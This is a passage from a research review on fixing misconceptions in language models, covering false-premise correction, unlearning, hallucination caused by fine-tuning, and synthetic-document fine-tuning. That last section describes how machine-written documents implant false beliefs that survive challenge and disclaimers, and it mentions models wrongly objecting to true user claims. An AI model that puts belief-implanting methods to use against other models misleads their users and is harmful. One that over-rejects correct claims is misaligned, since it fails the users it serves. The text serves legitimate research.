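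Over-rejection matters more when fewer questions rest on false assumptions. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 questions to a chatbot rest on one. If training raises the share of these that the model catches from 46% to 76%, the model corrects 15 more of them. But if the same training makes it wrongly object to an extra 5% of the other 950 questions, it spoils about 48 good answers. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) criticizes research on false assumptions for this reason. Most methods prompt a model to list a question's assumptions and check each one, and researchers usually test them on collections in which false assumptions are far more common than in real use. According to the paper's full title, weak checking of assumptions degrades general question answering.

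A fairer test would report accuracy separately for true and false claims, as *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) does. The paper also varies how strongly the user's query assumes the claim is true.

The opposite failure is also common. Models that can recognize a claim as false often don't correct it when a user's request assumes it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests 300 false premises built into ordinary tasks, such as a request to explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion, and finds that routine requests make models less likely to correct them. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the premises, so most are not popular misconceptions. Still, the same immunized model could reject too many bare claims and also fail to correct false premises in requests, and testing it on a list of false statements would reveal neither problem.

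### Training a model to correct errors during a task

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, trained a model to correct the user in the middle of a task. They added wrong equations to mathematics questions. For example, a user might ask how many pencils are in three boxes of 12 and add that the total is 3 + 12. The experiment tests whether the model will overrule its user, not whether it can unlearn a misconception, since few people believe this equation and the model can already do the calculation correctly.

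Untrained models mostly didn't try to correct the error. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, tried in only 9.25% of cases. When the researchers told it to correct errors, it tried in 94.25% of cases, but its accuracy on the final answers rose by less than 3 points.

The researchers therefore looked at where in the answer a correction helps most. A model writes its reasoning step by step, and each step depends on the ones before it. Inserting a true correction into the first step of Llama-3.2-11B's reasoning roughly doubled its accuracy compared with no intervention. Later corrections helped less. In the smallest model they tested, which had one billion parameters, a true correction that came after a tenth of the reasoning could be worse than no intervention.

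They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples, each with a true correction in the first step. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers among questions that the original model answered correctly in an initial run without the wrong equations.

| GPT-4o-mini | Question alone | Question with wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.03 | 85.64 |
| Told to correct errors | 96.13 | 88.21 |
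| Fine-tuned | 95.31 | 95.11 |
| Fine-tuned and told to correct errors | 95.71 | 95.68 |

Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the wrong equations. Feng and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone reached 95.68%, but according to their table, that score also required the instruction. The difference of about half a point is well within the margin of error.

On the clean questions, accuracy fell from 98.03% to 95.31%, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The drop looks small compared with the gain, and part of it may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that the original model had already answered correctly once, so any other model of equal ability would tend to score slightly lower on them. It would miss a few that the original got right, and it would get no credit for answering questions that the original got wrong, because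 those had been excluded.

The clean questions don't measure over-rejection, however, because they contain no added equations, and no other condition has the user supply a correct one. This gap is serious because the fine-tuned model attempted a correction every time it saw a wrong equation, and every training example had contained one, so it may have learned to object to whatever the user supplies. Even in the best condition, only 80.37% of its corrections were accurate, so it also corrected the user wrongly or incompletely about one time in five, although it usually still reached the right answer. The remaining steps of a math problem give the model a chance to recover, but after opening with "No" to a true claim about vaccines, it is more likely to go on to justify the denial.

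### Correct answers or unlearning?

Another approach is to train the model to stop giving a false statement as an answer. In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared this with training on true answers. Their study, unlike the immunization study, tested the model on both true and false claims. They took claims about climate change from two existing datasets, had GPT-4-Turbo write a question to fit each claim, and replaced questions that revealed that a claim was false. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the false answers to implant errors, some of them real misconceptions, that they could try to remove.

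They used three kinds of repair. The first was SFT on true answers. The second was unlearning, which trains the model to give the false answers a lower probability. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, just reverses ordinary training and raises the SFT loss on the false answers. A variant called gradient difference also continues ordinary training on examples that the model should retain:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta;\ \text{examples to keep}) - L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta;\ \text{false answers})$$

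Minimizing this quantity makes the false answers less probable without badly damaging the rest of the model. The third repair, retrieval, left the weights unchanged and gave the model relevant true statements when it was asked a question.

GPT-4-Turbo compared each of the model's answers to held-out questions with the reference claim and labelled the answer as the same, contradictory, or different but compatible. The table gives the percentages for the first two labels. A good model should agree with the true claims and contradict the false ones.

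| Llama-2-7B-chat | Agrees with true claim | Contradicts true claim | Agrees with false claim | Contradicts false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 63.5 |
| After training on false answers | 31.4 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Repaired with true answers | 59.2 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 59.5 |
| Repaired with gradient difference | 41.1 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 54.1 |
| Repaired with gradient ascent | 24.2 | 44.9 | 26.4 | 54.1 |
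| Repaired with retrieval | 59.4 | 22.7 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning false answers counters misinformation better than training on true ones, but the evidence is weak. The model agreed with 16.9% of false claims after unlearning with gradient difference, compared with 22.3% after training on true answers. All of the percentages for false claims are consistent with a test set of 148, so the difference would be 25 answers against 33, which could easily be due to chance.

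The difference on true claims is much larger and favours training on true answers. After gradient difference, the model agreed with only 41.1% of true claims, and 47.7% of its answers neither agreed with the true claim nor contradicted it, compared with 23.2% after training on true answers. Gradient difference seems to have shifted much of the probability from false answers to irrelevant ones, which are only modestly better than a myth for a user who wants to know why sea levels are rising. A training set that includes both the false answer and its correction could in principle avoid this problem.

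The training method also mattered. When the researchers repeated the repair with LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights, training on true answers brought agreement with true claims back to only 50.8%. They had left the LoRA settings largely untuned, so the comparison is rough. The immunization study used LoRA throughout, and full fine-tuning might have changed its results.

They also checked whether training on false climate claims had affected the model's answers about simple facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Agreement with the correct answers fell by 6.8 points and contradictions rose by 6, which they regard as essentially no damage. A Llama-3 model trained on the same falsehoods with LoRA showed no increase in contradictions. The effect on other subjects seems much smaller than Joshi and colleagues saw when they trained Alpaca on false answers. However, few people have misconceptions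 about facts this simple, so the check can't show whether the model became more willing to repeat myths about other subjects.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the researchers introduced the falsehoods themselves, with a few passes of fine-tuning. Llama-2 had already learned a good deal of accurate climate science in pretraining, and Fore and colleagues suggest that unlearning worked because the model could revert to it. If a misconception dominates the pretraining text, the model may have much less accurate knowledge to revert to, and suppressing the misconception could just bring up the next most common error.

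## Changing what a model believes with synthetic documents

Fore and colleagues' climate falsehoods may have been easy to remove because a few passes of fine-tuning had implanted them only shallowly. Fine-tuning can also implant false claims much more deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models treat invented claims as if they had learned them in pretraining, because controlling what a model believes can be useful in safety research. The same method could install a correction, but they didn't test this, so their results are only indirect evidence about removing misconceptions.

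### How the method works

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on machine-written documents that take a claim for granted. Researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, for example one where professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and comes up with ideas for each kind. It then writes the documents and revises them.

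For each claim, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They usually used LoRA to implant one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The model learns to predict the whole text, as in pretraining, rather than a target answer to a question. The loss excludes only a short tag at the start of each synthetic document.

The tag and the web pages reduce models' tendency to bring up the implanted subject where it is barely relevant. Without them, for example, a model trained on false claims about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, could mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy.

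The researchers compared this method with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions to convince a model of the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective set. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer involved in recalling a fact and changes a matrix there, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F. AlphaEdit works on single statements, so they had to break each description into many short statements.

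### Testing how deep the belief goes

A model could learn to repeat a claim when asked and ignore it everywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested, for each of 24 false claims, whether the model used the claim in related contexts, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. "Belief" here is shorthand for doing well on these tests.

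The researchers tested related contexts by asking the models for things like code for a smart oven, or an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. An oven that runs hotter wears out sooner, so the estimate depends on the baking temperature even though the question doesn't mention it. The prompted models and the document-trained models used most of the false claims in their answers, but the edited models mostly didn't.

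In a further experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse in related contexts. If corrections behave the same way, training on one question and answer per myth could improve a model's quiz scores while it still relied on the myth when helping with a task.

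Prompting did much worse when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models kept to most claims and sometimes defended them with details from the synthetic documents.

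More reasoning didn't help either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. Its belief barely changed, and it switched sides partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

The model might still have been pretending to hold the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that role-play and sensitivity to context remain concerns with implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues checked for role-play by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. This model did well on direct questions but, unlike the document-trained models, dropped the claim when told to scrutinize its reasoning.

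In one test, however, document-trained models gave up the false claim much more often when a simulated web search returned the true account. Ordinary models were about as easily swayed by search results supporting the false claim, so the test mainly shows how much models defer to search results. A corrected model might likewise return to a myth after finding a web page that repeats it.

### What the probes found

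Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, it classified the false version as true and the original truth as false. This is encouraging for corrections because it suggests that documents presupposing one answer can also displace a competing one. But the probe also classified false claims as true when they were introduced only by prompting, even though prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged, so the result is weak evidence of belief.

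A stricter test used 60 subjects and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted false claims about 20 subjects, true claims about another 20, and no claims about the last 20. They trained a probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The training data included many implanted falsehoods, so the probe could learn any feature that distinguished them from truths, but it still failed to detect the most plausible ones. The table shows how the results depended on the kind of claim.

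| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed all |
| Event shortly before it ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air | Mostly kept | Detected |
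| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often dropped | Detected |

A probe's ability to detect implanted statements doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was.

A different technique provides some support. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. They counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared while Qwen3-8B processed a false claim. These words appeared often when the claim was new to the model, but rarely when the model had trained on documents presupposing it.

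### Which claims fail, and where a correction would fall

The method is least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave the false answer on multiple-choice questions, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Models usually came to believe the more plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while more documents helped with egregious ones.

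It is unclear where correcting a misconception would fall on this scale. A model that has learned the knuckle myth gives the truth a low probability, which suggests that the correction will be hard to implant. But the truth about knuckles fits well with what the model knows about joints, whereas an inverse cube law conflicts with almost everything else it knows about physics. A true correction may therefore be easier to implant than an equally improbable falsehood. To test this, researchers would have to choose myths that a model actually repeats and train it on documents that presuppose the truth.

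It would also be expensive to do this for every myth. Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At those prices, generating 40,000 documents for each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions would cost about $65,000 or $13,000, not including training. Someone would still have to list the myths, since Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether implanting one claim changes a model's answers about unrelated claims.

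### Documents that carry disclaimers

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop a model from learning a false claim. They stated at the top of every document that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong.

Both disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy, so they could use the warning, but during training they either didn't use it or learned the claims despite it. More conspicuous warnings, including one that attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", didn't work any better.

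A different instruction did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents. They began each conversation by telling the model that a set of facts was false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction for testing, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, but still weakened belief considerably.

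These results partly fit the truthful-persona hypothesis, in which a model keeps track of who is speaking. But that hypothesis also suggests a model should learn more from credible sources than doubtful ones. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real institutions, believable fictional ones or none at all, and this made no clear difference to belief. Removing technical language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Credibility may matter more in pretraining, where a model sees many sources disagree.

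The disclaimer experiments are a reason for caution about training a model on complete fact-checks, which also contain false claims labelled as false. But they don't show that fact-checks spread myths, because each document in the experiments had a disclaimer followed by hundreds of words written as if the claim were true, while most of a good fact-check is argument against the claim.

### Why the format of a correction could matter

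The loss formula helps explain how a labelled falsehood can still teach the falsehood. Suppose a document consists of a label $d$, sentences $m$ that state a myth, and a correction $c$. When a model trains on the whole document, the loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{document}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(d) - \log \pi_\theta(m \mid d) - \log \pi_\theta(c \mid d, m)$$

The middle term shrinks as the myth becomes more probable after the label. Ideally, the model would learn only that falsehoods tend to follow such labels. But the same weights produce its answers when no label is present, and the disclaimer experiments suggest that much of what it learns carries over to those answers.

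The claim-and-correction pairs used for model immunization avoid this because their loss covers only the correction. They should be safer than whole documents, as long as the correction doesn't repeat the myth at length.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that it matters which text the loss covers. They implanted false claims by training on conversations between a user and an assistant. This worked as well as training on documents when the loss covered both sides of the conversation, but less well when it covered only the assistant's replies. The assistant asserted the claim in both versions, so the experiment doesn't directly compare corrections in the two formats.

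A third option is to write documents that presuppose the truth without mentioning the myth. For example, a hand surgeon's leaflet could mention knuckle cracking as a harmless habit, and an insurer's guide could leave it off a list of arthritis risks. This would keep the variety that helped models use implanted claims in related contexts, without training them to write the myth. The model might still not recognize the myth when a user states it, so the documents would probably work best alongside some direct corrections.

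### Effects on other true and false statements

Training on one false claim may also affect how a model represents truth in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study published on an online forum, examined this in two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Its author trained them on synthetic documents for three false claims, and used a probe to estimate how strongly they represented 40 simple statements as true, such as "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*".

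The table gives the average probability of truth that the probe assigned to the true statements and to the false ones. The gap is the difference between the two averages, and some gaps are off by 0.01 because of rounding. The last three rows are controls, which the author ran only on the larger model.

| Trained on | 8B, true statements | 8B, false statements | 8B, gap | 3B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
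| Nothing further | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic that varies by place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 | – |
| Helpful-assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 | – |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | – |

The gap between true and false statements shrank after fine-tuning on each false claim, and the effect remained when the author retrained the probe on the fine-tuned models. In the larger model, almost all of the change came from true statements scoring as less true. The author concludes that exposure to false facts specifically makes truth and falsehood harder to separate.

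The mathematics control makes this doubtful, because correct solutions to ordinary problems reduced the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false claims. The dwarf planet claim is also a poor example of a falsehood that contradicts what the model knows, because the probe already gave it a probability of 0.85 in the larger model before training, yet the gap still fell by 0.15. A large amount of text on one narrow subject may be enough to cause the effect. The experiments lack a control with synthetic documents about a true claim, which would test this explanation and show whether corrections in this format carry the same risk.

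Implanted claims also spread less to related beliefs in the larger model. After training on the baking documents, the probability of the target claim rose by 0.38, but the average probability of claims that should follow from it fell by 0.02. Only the arithmetic documents clearly shifted related claims in the expected direction. The oven and bakery results, which seem to conflict with this, came from a much larger model's written answers.

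Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. They asked the models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for the two groups.

They also developed an alternative that mostly avoided this, training one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt before each document. The model learned to treat whatever claim appeared there as something it knew. On simple questions about new claims, it acted on the claim without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. But it abandoned the claim more easily than document-trained models when a user pushed back, and it would presumably accept a myth in the prompt as readily as a correction.

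None of this training measurably lowered scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU. A developer who checked a corrected model only on such tests could miss damage to its ability to tell what is real.

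## How training on new facts raises hallucination

Fine-tuning a model on short, true answers can also make it miss questions it used to answer correctly, if many of those answers are new to it. This matters for removing misconceptions because the truth about a myth may be new to a model that has learned the myth.

Researchers who study this problem usually define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition excludes myths the model already repeated, so their experiments measure how much training harms correct answers, but not whether it removes false ones.

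In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the common conjecture that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. Their training data came from EntityQuestions, a set of short questions generated from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

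### Four degrees of knowledge

The researchers first had to find out which facts were new to the model. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four example questions with answers. For every prompt, they recorded the greedy answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled partly at random. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

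| Category | Rule | Question and correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never correct, sampled answer sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Film director, actor, musician, journalist |
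| Unknown | No answer correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

About 24% of the facts were highly known and 36% were unknown. The "unknown" label seems reliable because models fine-tuned on other facts answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### Slow to learn, and harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the set, which was enough for the model to learn every example. The test questions were about different people and places, so the new facts couldn't help the model answer them.

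The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate validation questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the training set made little difference to accuracy. But after 50 epochs, the model was clearly less accurate than one trained only on the known facts from the same set, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

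A simple equation, fitted to results from every epoch, explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Accuracy is in percent, $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown, learning all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, training on such a set gave 43.0% accuracy with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

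The overall scores are low because a third of the test questions were about unknown facts. The damage is much easier to see on the highly known questions. The table shows percent accuracy for models each trained on a single category.

| Trained only on | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, early stopping | Highly known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
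| Maybe known facts | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known facts | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

A model trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts got nearly half of the "highly known" questions wrong, meaning those the original model had answered correctly with all ten prompts. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of question that were missing from the training set, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds it included. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

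Gekhman and colleagues got the best results by fine-tuning on facts the model recalled correctly only some of the time, rather than those it recalled most reliably. This improved accuracy on other inconsistently recalled facts, with little loss of accuracy on other kinds of facts. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. They tested only one model, and only on questions with very short answers.

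### The same effect in newer models

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, mainly the small Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They then tested it on other highly known facts of the same kinds.

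The model learned the question format in the first one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning on question-answering. Two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, lost somewhat less, ending 11 or 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

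Accuracy on facts that the small model only maybe knew fell more, from about 64% to 43%. On weakly known facts, accuracy was about 15 to 17% before training. It stayed near 14% when the training set included unknown facts, but dropped to 4 or 5% when the model trained only on highly known ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts makes the harder ones less accessible. Training only on facts a model knows well may therefore suppress the rare correct answers that a correction needs to bring out.

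### Habit, capacity or interference

One possible explanation is that the model learns to guess more often, because every training example rewards it for giving an answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Another is that new facts take up capacity that old ones needed. A third is that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations inside the model, in which case the damage should fall mostly on old facts that resemble the new ones.

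To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. In one version, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, answers and training were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both versions.

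Training on a million new facts lowered the score on held-out facts about real places by 39 points when the new facts used name-like places, but by no more than about 4 points when they used identifiers. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause, since the model had to store equally many facts in both cases. The type of answer hardly mattered, as the drops were still 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers when invented countries or random labels replaced the real countries.

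They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with random ones. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. A score of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each type.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
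|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simplified model of memory explains why similarity should matter. Suppose the network represents each subject, such as Milan, by a vector $k$ and each answer, such as Italy, by a vector $u$, and that all the facts share one matrix linking subjects to answers. One training step on a new fact, with subject $n$ and answer $a$, then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

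$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_n,\,k_h\rangle$$

$\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives for the new subject. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is zero when two vectors are perpendicular. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' vectors. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once Greece or another country scores higher than Italy. Facts whose correct answer leads by a small margin should be forgotten first, which fits the heavier losses among maybe-known facts.

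When a model learns many new facts, the theory predicts that forgetting of an old fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The published similarities don't fit this prediction well. The squares of 0.45 and 0.71 are about 0.2 and 0.5, so a million identifiers should have accumulated roughly 40 times as much overlap as 10,000 name-like places. Yet the identifiers caused less forgetting, at most about 4 points compared with 10. Part of the measured similarity may be common to almost any text and irrelevant to the facts. Kaplan and colleagues offer the theory only as a qualitative account, and this mismatch is a reason not to use it to predict how much damage a given set of corrections would do.

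The experiment also doesn't fully exclude a learned habit of guessing. It rules out a habit that ignores how a question looks, because training on the identifiers would have produced that just as well. But a question about Bergadena looks much more like a question about Milan than one about Loc_fcfb46ee does, so the habit could also carry over more easily from name-like places. Measurements inside the model somewhat support interference, since the representations of held-out places shifted about twice as far with name-like places as with identifiers. However, a habit tied to the look of a question might produce a similar shift, and both mechanisms may contribute.

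### When a whole type of fact is new

Real training sets usually mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, but all the facts of one kind may be new to the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, so that they knew which facts were new to it. They then fine-tuned it on questions about people from those biographies.

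In four further versions, they replaced all the facts of one type with facts about the remaining people. In one version, for example, every birth year was new, while the death years, universities and majors were familiar. After only three epochs, accuracy on old facts of the replaced type fell by an average of 29 points, to less than half its earlier level. Accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points on average for the other three types, and by about 3.5 points on real questions from EntityQuestions.

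The loss depended heavily on whether any familiar facts of that type remained. Accuracy declined slowly when Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of the birth years with new ones and kept the rest, but much faster when they added the same number of new birth years and removed all the familiar ones. Part of that difference may come from training on fewer birth-year questions overall. Still, early stopping may not be enough protection when one subject in the training set is entirely new, as could be the case with a batch of corrections about a recent vaccine.

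They also varied the wording of questions that required some reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number. Training on new facts lowered accuracy by 25.6% on the trained questions, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. The damage spread more through similar wording than through shared meaning. This agrees with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, in which damage spread between real place names, such as Milan, and name-like ones, such as "Bergadena", that were similar only in form.

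Dang and colleagues attribute the increase in hallucination to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. After training on new facts, the model attended less to the person's name when producing an answer. An unfamiliar name doesn't help the model predict the answer, so it may learn to rely on the rest of the question. When they added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers, the model hallucinated much less on old facts of the replaced type and on EntityQuestions. But on EntityQuestions its attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

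### Limiting the damage

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it works by ending training before the model has learned most of the new facts. Removing those facts from the training set gives similar protection and allows longer training. Neither method is much use to someone who wants the model to learn them.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their target answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both with early stopping and after 50 epochs. But it answered only 58.7% of the questions with early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs. Multiplying these figures gives correct answers to about 36% and 34% of all questions, compared with 43.0% and 38.8% after ordinary training. The method prevents many wrong answers but also loses some right ones. For a myth,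 it would at best replace the false answer with no answer.

#### Staying close to an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, which trains the model on the new answers while penalizing it for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, to teach it the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

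$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{teacher},t}\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\theta,t}\big)$$

The sum runs over the $T$ tokens of a training example, and training averages the loss over examples. The terms $p_{\text{teacher},t}$ and $p_{\theta,t}$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the current model give to each possible next token at position $t$. The weight $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly training keeps the model's predictions close to the teacher's. The temperature $\tau$ divides the models' raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Their setting of 0.5 makes the most probable tokens count for more.

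With this loss, accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. The best of them, LoRA, which many of the experiments on corrections used, left held-out accuracy at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation. The benefit came from preserving the teacher's most likely answers. In a test with name-like places, matching only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as matching the whole vocabulary, while matching 76 random tokens didn't help.

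#### Training only part of the network

Developers can keep a model from learning new facts by training only part of the network. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and is thought to hold much of the factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of facts the 1.5B model answered correctly at the end of training with each method.

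| Method | New facts | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Only feed-forward weights | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Only attention weights | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation, all weights | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, no unknown facts in training | – | 95.8 |

With attention-only training, the model learned almost none of the new facts but still picked up the question format and answered 94.6% of the known training facts correctly. The remedy is less general than it appears in the table, because training all of the attention weights did not protect old facts in the two larger models. For those models, Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one matrix in each attention block.

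#### Ending with familiar facts

Dang and colleagues changed the order of the training data instead. Their method, KnownPatch, trains the model first on new facts and then on a small number of known ones, which make up 5 to 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same data worked much less well. Even 5% helped, and the benefit extended to types of fact that the final portion didn't cover, so the method does more than remind the model of particular facts. Their tests measured accuracy on old facts, however, so it isn't clear how many new facts the model retains after the final stage.

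#### A test on ordinary instruction data

Developers rarely fine-tune on bare lists of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tried their methods on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca model's training dataset, which contains instructions and responses of many kinds. They measured accuracy on held-out facts, and they measured response quality with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares each response with a reference response. The table gives percentages.

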